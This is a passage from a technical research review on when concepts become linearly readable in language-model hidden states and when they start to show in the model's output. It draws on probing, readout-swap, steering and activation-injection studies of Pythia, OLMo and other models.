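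Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and the second is always 1. The readout's row for "is" is (0, 3) and its row for "are" is (0, 1). The difference between the rows, (0, −2), points along the second axis, while the hidden states differ along the first. A probe with weights (1, 0) distinguishes plural from singular subjects every time, but the model scores "is" at 3 and "are" at 1 after every subject, so it picks the right verb half the time.

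The next table shows what happens if the row for "are" changes and everything else stays the same:

| Row for "are" | Score of "are", plural subject | Score of "are", singular subject | Score of "is" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 50 per cent |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 50 per cent |
| (3, 1) | 4 | −2 | 3 | 100 per cent |

With the row (1, 1), the readout already responds to grammatical number, but accuracy stays at 50 per cent because "is" still scores higher than "are" every time. A change in the hidden state could also produce correct agreement. If the state's first entry grew from ±1 to ±3 while the row stayed at (1, 1), "are" would again score 4 after plural subjects and −2 after singular ones.

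If the row goes from (0, 1) to (1, 1) while the plural hidden state goes from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the score of "are" rises from 1 to 4. Here Δh·w is 0, h·Δw is 1 and Δh·Δw is 2, so two thirds of the rise depends on both changes.

Training tends to align the two directions by changing both the output rows and the hidden states. Each training example pulls the correct token's row towards the hidden state and pushes the other rows away. If "is" and "are" were the only tokens, the original model in the example would give "are" a probability of 12 per cent. Training on one plural and one singular prompt would then move the row for "are" in the direction (1, 0.76), so the token's score would start to depend on number. The same two prompts would also push the hidden states apart along the second axis, where the rows already differ. The faster of these two changes contributes more to the alignment.

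### The probe and the model's choice at step 512

The 320 simple prompts in the main test combine 20 nouns, each in the singular and the plural, with eight phrases such as "to the cabinet". In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was close to its ceiling by step 512, while the model's own choice was at chance.

They also ran a readout swap, which scores the hidden states from one checkpoint with the readout from another. They tried every intermediate checkpoint's readout on the step-512 hidden states, and the best result was also at chance.

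A wider set of tests used a slightly different linear probe. The "varied" prompts have more nouns and verbs, and the noun before the verb can be singular or plural. All figures are percentages correct:

| Model and prompts | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Probe, step 2,000 | Model, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, simple | 60 | 93 | 50 | 49 | 100 | 100 |
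| Pythia-6.9B, varied | 43 | 95 | 49 | 48 | 100 | 90 |
| Pythia-1B, simple | 45 | 97 | 50 | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-1B, varied | 53 | 98 | 48 | 48 | 100 | 93 |
| Pythia-6.9B, reflexive pronouns | 60 | 63 | 48 | 48 | 85 | 90 |

Subject-verb agreement became linearly readable before the model followed it, whichever criterion is used. At step 512 the probe had passed a fixed threshold of 75 per cent, completed most of its own rise and gained over 30 points, while the model's accuracy had not changed. The size of the lead is uncertain because the model's accuracy had risen by the next saved checkpoint, step 1,000.

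The controls also suggest that the network itself changed. The step-0 baselines are fairly close to chance, and probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed below 56 per cent. The test nouns never appear in the fitting data, so the probe had to use a signal common to different plural nouns, found in the hidden state of a later word such as "cabinet". A probe that received only the words of the prompt stayed near chance, but the design guarantees this for the simple prompts, because the same phrases follow singular and plural subjects and the only clue is a noun the probe had not seen.

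By contrast, in indirect object identification, the task in which Lisa gives Jane a ring, the probe already scored 92.8 per cent at step 0. Most of what it read was present before any learning, even though comparing dates alone would show a long lead for the probe here too.

For the reflexive pronouns in the table, the probe and the model improved together. In a prompt such as "Katherine can't help", the model has to choose between "herself" and "himself", and the probe has to identify the gender. This probe's task was harder than the agreement probe's because it was tested on names missing from its fitting data, and the model's score also includes some items about number. Still, the result shows that probing these models does not always find a rule to be readable before the model follows it.

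### A second measurement in a smaller model

Pythia-410M shows the same order. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) compared when a probe and a behavioural test improved fastest, with training steps on a logarithmic scale. The probe, which predicted whether the coming verb would be singular or plural, improved fastest around step 297, averaged over the layers. Accuracy on a standard set of agreement sentences improved fastest around step 1,414, the logarithmic midpoint between steps 1,000 and 2,000. These points are about two checkpoint intervals apart, and a high baseline does not make either one earlier under this criterion.

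However, the probe and the behavioural test used different sentences. In the probe's sentences, one to four nouns of the opposite number stand between the subject and the verb. Predicting the verb's number from the last word alone is right 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 66.9 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. This is probably because the last word is often one of the misleading nouns, so a plural noun there suggests a singular verb. The probe reached 93 per cent, clearly above the 84.7 per cent baseline, only after about 1,000 steps.

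The probe's fastest improvement might therefore partly reflect better reading of the last word. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by measuring selectivity against a control task that assigns random labels to last words. This accounts for memorised words, but perhaps not for a general ability to recognise plural nouns.

Comparing training steps across Pythia models of different sizes is reasonable because their abilities tended to develop after a similar number of tokens. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found this pattern when it tracked agreement and other tasks in models with 70 million to 12 billion weights.

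### What 50 per cent accuracy can hide

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both prompts right, whereas a model can score 50 per cent on single prompts by guessing or by always giving the same answer. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred singular verbs, and no model had reached 2 per cent of pairs correct by step 512. By step 2,000, the median for the Pythia-410M runs was 96.9 per cent, and Pythia-1B reached 99.0 per cent.

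The model's early output may therefore contain information about number that accuracy doesn't show. Let the hidden state be m + s after a plural subject and m − s after the matching singular one, so that m is the part they share. If d is the row for "are" minus the row for "is", then the lead of "are" over "is" is:

- m·d + s·d after the plural subject
- m·d − s·d after the singular subject

The model gets both right only if s·d is greater than the absolute value of m·d. Otherwise, a general preference for one verb hides the model's response to number. In the example's middle row, s·d is 1 and m·d is −2, so the model always prefers "is". The probe avoids this problem because its fitted constant, b, can cancel the shared part.

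Yao and colleagues use a measure that removes the general preference. They take the correct verb's logarithmic lead over the wrong one and average it over singular and plural subjects, which cancels the m·d terms and leaves s·d. For Pythia-410M, the median was 3.35 at step 2,000 and 3.39 at the end of training. Plotting this measure beside the probe's accuracy from step 0 to step 2,000 would show whether the output was already responding to the subject's number at step 512. If it was, the probe's head start in the table would come partly from scoring the output only by which verb was more likely.

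The choice of prompts also affects measured accuracy. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) separated results by the number of the subject and of the noun nearest the verb. They tested PolyPythia, a released set of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights that includes ten training runs of each size. At first, the models preferred "is" on every prompt because it is the more common word. Between about steps 128 and 512, they began to choose the verb that matched the nearest noun, so accuracy rose sharply on prompts like "The keys" but fell when a plural noun followed a singular subject. Accuracy improved in every condition only later.

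These results differ slightly from those of Yao and colleagues, who found only singular choices at step 512. But a model that always chooses the singular and one that agrees with the nearest noun would both score exactly 50 per cent on He and colleagues' simple prompts. All eight phrases end in a singular noun, so a model that agrees with the nearest noun also always chooses the singular, such as "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

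In another of He and colleagues' tests, Pythia-1B's output did depend on the prompt at step 512. On prompts like "The author that admires the senators", the model chose the correct verb only 22 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, always choosing the same form would score 50 per cent. The model must have been following a misleading cue, most likely the nearest noun.

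In simple prompts with another noun between the subject and the verb, the hidden state carries the subject's number past that noun before the model's output uses it. When there is no noun in between, the output begins to improve in roughly the same period as the probes, and it is unclear which comes first.

### Whether a slow readout explains the delay

The readout changes greatly during this period. He et al. broke its rows down into recurring directions, called features, and followed each feature's strength through training. In three sizes of Pythia, the readout changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600. In Pythia-160M, they also probed the rows directly for 35 word categories, such as animal nouns. Median accuracy rose from 50 per cent at the start of training to 87 per cent at the end, and all 35 categories were readable by step 1,000.

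That timing is consistent with a slow readout, but hidden states also change quickly then, so swapping readouts between checkpoints tests the explanation more directly. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, applying the step-1,000 readout to Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states lowered next-token loss by 1.50 nats, giving the correct tokens about 4.5 times as much probability on average. With step-512 hidden states, the loss fell by only 0.15 nats, or about 16 per cent more probability.

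English makes up 2.3 per cent of the tokens in that test, and its gains were much smaller. The best readout improved English predictions by 0.05 nats for step-256 states and 0.06 nats for step-512 states. The step-1,000 readout made English predictions worse for the step-256 states. The readout lagged much less on English, the language of the agreement test, than on the whole collection of text.

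For agreement itself, the most important result is that no intermediate readout, including the one from step 2,000, beat chance on Pythia-6.9B's hidden states from step 512. The step-2,000 readout chose the right verb on all the simple prompts when it used hidden states from its own checkpoint. If only the readout had still needed to change after step 512, the step-2,000 readout should have worked on the earlier hidden states too. The hidden states must therefore have changed between these checkpoints in a way that the later readouts depend on.

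A different readout might still have worked at step 512, because the probe's success shows that a suitable boundary existed. But He and colleagues fitted the probe to a few hundred prompts on one question, while the rows for "is" and "are" must work wherever those words might appear. The later readouts had also adapted to later hidden states, which may hold the same information along different directions. Researchers could test this by freezing the rest of the network at step 512 and training only the readout on ordinary text. If agreement then appeared quickly, the readout would have been the main obstacle.

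He and colleagues excluded the final readout from the search and tested it on hidden states from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B. It raised accuracy on the simple prompts from 80.0 to 92.5 per cent. They then rotated the final readout so that its rows matched the step-1,000 rows as closely as possible overall, without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent.

The gain therefore depends on how the final rows are oriented relative to the hidden states, not on how they are arranged relative to each other. It could still be a real improvement, since a readout can learn agreement by turning its rows towards the number signal, and the rotation would undo that. But the rotation is fitted to the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and may disturb the small difference between "is" and "are" for unrelated reasons. The swap also applies to a stage when the model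 was already right on four prompts out of five, so it provides little evidence about the failure at step 512.

Two other results suggest that changes before the readout matter. He and colleagues took Pythia-1B's hidden states at step 1,000 and removed the eight directions that contributed most to agreement under the final readout. This removed at most 1 per cent of the hidden states' length, but the model's own accuracy fell from 78 to 50 per cent, so correct output at step 1,000 depended on a very small part of the hidden state. If this part was weaker or pointed in a different direction at step 512, the general preference for "is" could easily have outweighed its effect.

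Yao and colleagues traced how the finished Pythia-1B uses grammatical number. Ten neurons process it at the subject, one attention head carries most of it to the last word of the prompt, and eight neurons in the last two layers then affect the choice of verb. When they replaced these components' activations with those from a prompt with the opposite number, the verb preference moved 83 per cent of the way to that prompt's preference. The last eight neurons act on the hidden state before it reaches the readout. A network could therefore learn to carry number to the last word, where a probe can read it, before it learns to use number to choose the verb. Yao and colleagues describe the final network, so they do not show that these neurons were missing at step 512.

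In the simple prompts, the subject's number always matches the required verb form, so the probe could be detecting either one. Prompts such as "The key and the lock" would help separate the two, because each noun is singular but the verb should be plural. A probe fitted on the simple prompts should predict "singular" there if it detects the number of a noun, and "plural" if it detects the required verb form.

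### Changing only the readout's learning rate

He and colleagues trained small Pythia-style models with 31 million weights to test whether how fast the readout learns affects the delay. Three models had the same initial weights and saw the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the readout's learning rate, which sets the size of its updates. A fourth kept the normal readout rate but halved the warm-up, the initial period in which the whole model's learning rate rises.

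The tests on the Pythia models measured prediction of token frequency, not subject-verb agreement. The probe predicted which of four frequency classes, from common to rare, the next token belonged to, and the behavioural test checked the class of the model's top prediction. The gap is the probe's accuracy minus the model's.

| Condition | Typical readout feature peaks at step | Readout changes most at step | Gap closes by step | Final loss, in nats |
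|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout learning rate × 0.25 | 128 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 3.405 |
| Normal | 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3.381 |
| Readout learning rate × 4 | 32 | 512 | 1,024 | 3.369 |
| Normal rate, half the warm-up | 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3.350 |

The faster the readout learned, the earlier it developed and the smaller the gap was at steps 256 and 512. Swapping readouts between checkpoints gave results consistent with this. In the slowest model, applying the step-512 readout to the step-256 hidden states lowered the loss by 0.91 nats, and the gain remained after the rotation. In the fastest model, each checkpoint's hidden states worked best with that checkpoint's own readout.

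Early in training, at step 128, the fastest model's loss was 1.20 nats lower than the normal model's and 2.08 nats lower than the slowest model's. By the end, all four models' losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. Comparing early checkpoints could therefore favour the fast readout, even though it made little difference to the final loss.

This is good evidence that a slow readout can delay what a model expresses, because the researchers changed the readout's speed directly. However, this also changed the hidden states, because the earlier layers learn from error signals that pass through the readout, and a faster readout gives them more useful signals sooner. The gap may have closed partly because the hidden states improved.

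The frequency measure is also a loose substitute for agreement. From step 2,048 on, the models' own predictions were more accurate than the probe in every condition, so the probe was not an upper limit on what the hidden states contained. He and colleagues rely on the order of the early gaps between conditions, not their size. Repeating the experiment with the agreement prompts would show whether the readout's speed also changes when "are" first scores higher than "is".

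### Limits of scale and of two-way choices

The learning-rate result comes from one model size, with a single training run per condition. The readout holds about 42 per cent of the weights in these small models but about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B, so the readout's learning rate may matter less in larger models. The runs also stopped while the learning rate was still near its peak, so the final losses are not those of fully trained models.

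In both Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, subject-verb agreement becomes readable before the model's output shows it. The two models learned from the same text in the same order, so the exact timing could depend on that text. He and colleagues also analysed the readout of OLMo-2-7B, which has a different design and training data. The readout's largest reorganisation came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but it wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance, so it doesn't confirm the narrow early period found in Pythia.

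Finally, all these tests compare two verb forms and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. At the end of training, Pythia-6.9B ranked the correct verb above the wrong one in 75 per cent of prompts like "The author that admires the senators", but the correct verb was never its top prediction. The behavioural date therefore marks when the model starts to rank the correct form above the wrong one, which may not be when it starts to generate text with correct agreement.

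## Bindings and injected sentences: information that stays readable while answers are wrong

On the simple agreement prompts, He and colleagues found that Pythia's own choices had caught up with the probe by step 2,000. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia-1.4B lists of paired words and asked for the partner of one of them, and the gap between the probe and the model's answers grew throughout training. By the end, a probe could find the right word on most of the prompts that the model got wrong. In a study of OLMo 3, the gap narrowed. A probe could locate a disturbance in the model's activations early in pretraining, but the model could report the location only much later.

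### The binding task

Each of Ravulapalli and Chadha's prompts lists several pairs, which they call bindings, such as "baker: repair" and "pilot: sweep". A block of filler tokens follows, then a question such as "The task for pilot is:". The correct answer here is "sweep". The pairs are drawn at random for every prompt, so the model can't rely on anything it has learned about pilots. Its answer is whichever of 25 task words gets the highest score.

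Ravulapalli and Chadha use 1/K as their main baseline, where K is the number of pairs in the prompt. A probe might detect which task words appear in the prompt without linking them to names, and guessing among those words would be right 1/K of the time. For six pairs that is 16.7 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for guessing among all 25 words.

An earlier study, *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), tested whether such probes do more than detect which words are present. It kept a list of eight name-task pairs fixed and asked about each name in turn. A probe that detected only the words present, or the most recent one, would be right one time in eight. Across 16 models, the probes beat that figure by 37 percentage points on average, so they generally used the link between name and task.

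Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found one way models store such links. The model adds matching vectors, which serve as tags, to the two members of a pair, and answers a question about a name by finding the word whose tag matches the name's. When they swapped the tags of two names in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 1 per cent, because the model gave each name the other's partner. They found these tags in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model.

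Readability in Pythia also depends on model size. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted probes to a fixed middle layer and calculated the rank correlation between probe accuracy and training step. The correlation is 1 if accuracy rises at every checkpoint and near 0 if it has no trend.

| Pythia model | Checkpoints | Rank correlation | Probe accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 9 | −0.24 | At or barely above 1/K |
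| 410M | 10 | 0.47 | At or barely above 1/K |
| 1B | 14 | 0.89 | 65 to 71 per cent |
| 1.4B | 7 | 1.00 | 65 to 71 per cent |
| 6.9B | 7 | 0.96 | 65 to 71 per cent |

The figures for the two smallest models are consistent with no trend. In the 1.4B model, accuracy rose at each of the seven checkpoints, which would happen by chance in one of 5,040 random orderings.

### A gap that widens

For Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha also counted how often the probe was right when the model was wrong. Each checkpoint answered 400 prompts of six pairs each, and they chose the probe's layer separately for each checkpoint.

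| Step | Model right | Model wrong | Probe right on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 | 330 | 75 (23 per cent) |
| 8,000 | 79 | 321 | 74 (23 per cent) |
| 32,000 | 94 | 306 | 156 (51 per cent) |
| 143,000 | 128 | 272 | 225 (83 per cent) |

The model's accuracy on its own errors is zero by definition, so any probe will look better there. Knowing that the model is wrong also rules out its answer, and a random guess among the other five words would be right 20 per cent of the time. The probe barely beat that at steps 1,000 and 8,000, but was far above it by the end of training.

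The model also gets different prompts wrong as it improves, so the percentages describe different sets of prompts. The counts still show that the probe's lead over the model widened across all 400. This lead is the number of prompts that only the probe got right, minus the number that only the model got right. The second number is unknown, but it can't exceed the total the model got right. At step 1,000, the probe alone was right on 75 prompts, so its lead was at most 75 prompts, or 19 percentage points. At step 143,000, the probe alone was right on 225 prompts and the model was right on 128, so the lead was at least 97 prompts, or 24 points.

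A second implementation of the experiment, with separate analysis code, covered every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B and used the same layer throughout. Probe accuracy rose from 26 to 97 per cent, while the model's own accuracy reached 61 per cent. The gap grew by about 18 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training steps. The two curves showed no clear difference in when they began to rise, and the probe was already above the baseline at the first checkpoint, so the start of its rise can't be dated. The results are therefore evidence that readability rose faster and further than the model's own accuracy, but not that it started rising first.

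Much of the gap arises before the readout. At the end of training, a probe on Pythia-1.4B's final hidden state was right about 38 per cent of the time, roughly 32 points below a probe on the best layer. A slow readout is therefore a less natural explanation here than in the agreement tests, where the probe succeeded on the final hidden state itself.

Further training can reduce the errors. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, OLMo-2-7B made 58 errors in 400 prompts instead of 194, and probe accuracy rose from 79 to 95 per cent. But when another OLMo model was trained by reinforcement learning on code, its accuracy with ten pairs fell from 59 to 51 per cent over 2,400 steps. The refitted probe's accuracy showed no clear trend.

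### Why a correct probe doesn't show that the output lost the answer

These errors don't establish that the model has the answer and discards it when producing its output, as the earlier example with scores of 0 and Z − 2 shows. The model in that example always answers 0. Suppose its hidden state is simply Z, the correct answer. A probe on the hidden state is then right on every error, but so is a decoder that receives only the two scores, because the second score reveals Z. The answer is lost only when the highest score is chosen.

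Ravulapalli and Chadha express this through conditional entropy, the uncertainty about Z that remains once something else is known. Let R be the final hidden state, S the scores and Ẑ the model's choice. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, and neither calculation can add information about Z, so

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

In the example, the three values are 0, 0 and 1 bit. When we compare a probe with the model's choice, we are looking at the difference between the first and last values, but the readout accounts only for the difference between the first two.

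Something similar happens in real models. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered models' activations and asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer on every eligible trial, but it tended to be less confident in that answer when its activations had been altered. Picking the less confident of one altered and one unaltered run would identify the altered run about 65 per cent of the time. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked models yes-or-no questions about objects in images. Linear probes on a model's highest output scores could often recover an object's size or material, even when the question had not mentioned that property.

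The same reasoning limits a stronger claim in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026), that the answer is "encoded but not used". On prompts where Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong value for a key, a probe found the right one 74 per cent of the time, against a chance level of 2 per cent. But the paper compared the probe with the model's choice rather than its scores, which might also have carried the answer. The 2 per cent baseline is lenient too, because each prompt in that test assigned only two values. A probe that detected only which values were present could be right half the time by picking one at random.

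### Testing the hidden state against the scores

For a fairer comparison, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one linear decoder on Pythia-1.4B's final hidden state and another on its scores for the 25 task words. They fitted, tuned and tested the decoders on differently worded prompts, then compared the decoders' log loss, which is lower when a decoder gives the correct word a higher probability. The last column is the scores' log loss minus the hidden state's, so a positive number means the hidden-state decoder did better. All the results are for prompts the model got wrong.

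| Step | Errors | Accuracy from hidden state | Accuracy from scores | Difference in log loss (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 232 | 4.7 per cent | 2.6 per cent | −1.81 (−2.05 to −1.56) |
| 143,000 | 193 | 14.0 per cent | 18.1 per cent | −0.01 (−0.18 to 0.16) |

At the end of training, the hidden state had no detectable advantage. This removes the main evidence that the readout causes the errors, but it doesn't show that the readout preserves all the information. On the late errors, the hidden-state decoder was right less often than a random guess among the six words present, so with new wording there was little readable information for the readout to lose.

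An ideal decoder could calculate the scores from the hidden state, so it could never do worse with the hidden state than with the scores. The large deficit at step 1,000 must therefore come from fitting about 2,000 numbers per prompt with only 20 examples of each task word. The same problem could have hidden a real advantage of the hidden state at step 143,000.

Even when the model answered wrongly, its scores moved towards the correct answer during training. The correct word ranked second on 5 per cent of errors at step 1,000 and 22 per cent at step 143,000. Between those checkpoints, the median ratio of the winning word's probability to the correct word's fell from about 19 to 5.

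### Steering the model towards the probe's answer

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested whether changing the hidden state could correct the errors. They used steering, which adds a vector to the hidden state and lets the remaining layers run. The vector was half as long as the hidden state and pointed from the model's answer towards the correct word, towards the word the probe had picked, or in a random direction.

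| Model | Step | Errors | Repaired with correct word | Repaired with probe's word | Repaired with random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

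Steering the model towards the word the probe predicts doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and it changes nothing when the probe and the model agree. But when the probe is wrong, steering can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Steering lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy over all prompts from 25.5 to 23.8 per cent at step 8,000, but raised it from 32.3 to 75.3 per cent at step 143,000.

The benefit may have grown because the probe picked the correct word more often or because the model became more responsive to steering. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge both possibilities, but they didn't keep the paired results for individual prompts that would distinguish them.

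The totals still give a partial answer for Pythia-1.4B. Steering towards the probe's word and steering towards the correct word can have different repair rates only if the probe is sometimes wrong. At step 8,000 the rates differed by 61 percentage points, so the probe was right on at most 39 per cent of the errors. By the end of training, steering towards the probe's word repaired 64 per cent. Steering towards a wrong word should seldom produce the right answer, so the probe was probably right on about 60 per cent or more. Its better choice of words therefore accounts for much of the improvement after step 8,000. Between steps 1,000 and 8,000, the main change was that the model became more responsive to steering, since even steering towards the correct word had almost no effect at first. The chosen layer also differed between checkpoints, which may explain part of that change.

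Steering with the added vector can change the answer, but the unmodified model may not use that direction to choose its answers. The errors also don't seem to come from a general insensitivity to the direction, because Ravulapalli and colleagues found in the earlier study that the output was no less sensitive to the binding direction when the model was wrong.

### Locating an altered sentence in OLMo 3

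Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a probe with a model's own answers. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and disturbed its activations while it processed one of them. They told the model that sentences might be "altered from the inside" and asked which one had been. The task is adapted from *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), in which models picked the altered sentence out of ten with up to 88 per cent accuracy.

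To alter a sentence, they added the same vector to the hidden state of each of its words:

h ← h + α·r·v

Here v has length 1, r is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, and α sets the strength. Half the vectors stood for concepts such as "volcanoes" and half were random. The model's answer was the digit from 1 to 9 with the highest score, and the probe predicted the same digit from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Random guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

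The main comparison used α = 4, with the vector added at layer 0 and the probe at layer 24. On the untrained network, the probe was already right 37.2 per cent of the time, against 11.3 per cent with shuffled labels. After 8.4 billion training tokens, or 1,000 steps, it reached 98.3 per cent while the model's answers were still at chance. On the released base model, the probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model's answers were right 89.6 per cent of the time.

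Here the location became readable before the model answered correctly, under all the usual criteria. By step 1,000, the probe had passed any reasonable fixed threshold, completed nearly all of its rise and gained 61 points, while the model's answers were still at chance. Early training also made the location much easier to read with a weaker vector (α = 1), where the probe rose from 18.3 per cent at step 0 to 76.9 per cent by step 1,000. The high step-0 baseline with the stronger vector therefore does not explain the result.

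The information probably became readable long before the model could answer correctly. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of one of two sentences and tested ten pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B. The model's answers about the disturbance stayed near chance for most of pretraining and improved only at the last checkpoints. It could answer simple questions about the sentences' content well before that, so it wasn't just slow to learn the question format. They didn't fit a probe, and their disturbances differed from those of Rubin and colleagues, so comparing the two studies' curves can't show exactly how long the gap was.

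How far the gap closes depends on the layer where the vector is added. When Rubin and colleagues added it at layer 6 of the released model, the probe was right 83.1 per cent of the time and the model only 37.7 per cent. They chose layer 0 for the main comparison after seeing the results, because the released model answered best there, so the final 9.5-point gap is close to the best case for the model. The released model was also trained further on other data after the main pretraining stage, which may account for some of its improvement.

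The probes had an advantage because each trained on 288 labelled examples, while the model had only the wording of the question. The model may have carried a clear trace of the disturbance without connecting it to the word "altered". Ferrara found that training can teach this connection. None of eight models could report altered activations better than chance, but a model fine-tuned to do so succeeded almost perfectly, even with directions it had not trained on.

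*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to detect an injected concept largely to post-training, the stage after pretraining. But Rubin and colleagues found that a base model could accurately report where a disturbance was, so detecting a disturbance and locating one may develop at different stages.

Work on finished models suggests how a location could be readable but unreported. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) let models answer with either a position or "none". One group of attention heads affected whether the model reported any position, while one or two later heads helped select which. Resetting the first group to its undisturbed activity suppressed position reports, even when the later heads still supplied the location. This suppression can't fully explain the chance-level answers in early OLMo 3, because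 Rubin and colleagues scored only the digits 1 to 9, not "none". At that stage, the model must also have lacked a reliable way to turn the location into the correct digit.

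## When a readable concept starts to affect what the model does

A probe can succeed on activations that later layers don't use, so its success with the altered sentences in OLMo 3 doesn't show that the model used the information. Researchers test for use by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. They have done this across training checkpoints by pushing a language model towards an emotion, removing features that help a model choose a verb, and altering an image generator's internal description of what to draw.

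Models don't always start using a concept and showing the matching behaviour in the same order. A language model could express anger when prompted before researchers could steer it towards anger. Agreement features began to affect the model's output as accuracy rose. The image generator responded to internal changes before it responded to ordinary prompts. None of these three studies used a supervised linear probe to date when the concept became readable, so they provide much better evidence on how use relates to behaviour than on how it relates to readability.

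### When emotions become steerable

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies checkpoints from LLM360, a project that publishes its models' training history. The paper defines linear steerability as the ability to adjust a model's output through a linear change to its hidden states. Its main model is CrystalCoder, which has about seven billion weights.

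To find a direction for anger, She and colleagues paired short scenarios that would make someone angry with scenarios for other emotions. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each scenario, subtracted one hidden state in each pair from the other, and took the direction *v* along which these differences varied most. They then added 40 × *v* to the hidden states in the top ten layers while the model wrote a reply. ChatGPT rated how angry the reply was, using a steered reply from the finished chat model as its example of a 10. Before testing each checkpoint, they briefly fine-tuned it on dialogue because the base models rarely gave sensible replies.

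Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68 per cent of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust took longer, and steering towards them still had only a weak effect at the end of training.

She and her colleagues conclude that a model can represent a concept "well before it can be effectively steered to express it". Their evidence is that earlier checkpoints could already write angry replies when prompted. This shows that the model had some way of producing anger, but not that a linear probe could have read anger from its hidden states.

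Their own measure of linear structure, the dot product of *v* with the hidden states for new scenarios, doesn't show a long delay. For anger, it looked like noise before 48 per cent of training and exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers after 68 per cent, about when steering began to work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) supports a link of this kind. It found across several model families that steering works better when the two sets of activations are further apart.

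A supervised probe might have found anger earlier. The direction of greatest variation is not necessarily the one that best separates anger from other emotions, and early in training it accounted for little more variation than the next few directions did. If *v* was mostly noise, adding it would have failed even if the model was already using another direction for anger. Fitting a probe to labelled scenarios at each checkpoint would test whether anger was readable earlier.

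The date also depends on how strongly researchers steer the model. In the finished chat model, steering toward happiness at a strength of 40 left the replies neutral when applied to the last five layers, but produced "I'm so happy" when applied to the last 11. She and colleagues also report that the best strength differs between models. It could differ between checkpoints too, in which case a fixed strength would make some of them look less steerable than they are.

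They repeated the test with multiple-choice questions, using a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers. Steering began to raise accuracy after 65 per cent of training on one set of questions, 90 per cent on another and 98 to 99 per cent on the last two. On ARC-Challenge, one of the last two, the fine-tuned checkpoints already scored 40.5 per cent after 7 per cent of training, against roughly 25 per cent for guessing and 49.4 per cent at the end, so they performed well above chance long before steering helped. Early steering did affect the output, but it lowered accuracy, so the late date marks when steering began to help, which is a stricter test than whether it had any effect.

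### When agreement features start to affect the verb

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, removed information instead of adding it. They first had to identify the same feature in different checkpoints, whose hidden states may store it along different directions. A crosscoder does this by describing the hidden states of several checkpoints with one shared list of features:

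f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Here x_c is the hidden state at checkpoint c, and E_c and D_c are matrices learned for that checkpoint. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has one strength for a given token but a separate direction in each checkpoint. Training makes each reconstruction x̂_c close to x_c while keeping few features active at a time. Bayazit and colleagues used 16,384 features for the middle layer of Pythia-1B.

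To measure a feature's indirect effect, they set its strength to zero and asked how far this moved the model towards the wrong verb:

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

indirect effect = m without the feature − m with it

A positive value means the feature helped the model choose correctly. They estimated most of these effects from gradients, which avoids running the model again for every feature. The relative indirect effect is the size of a feature's effect at one checkpoint divided by the sum of its sizes at all the checkpoints compared. If removing a feature changes m by 0.02, 0.50 and 0.48 at three checkpoints, the relative effects are the same numbers, because they sum to 1. Effects a hundred times smaller would give the same relative effects, so the measure shows when a feature matters most but not how much it matters. It also ignores whether the feature helps or hurts.

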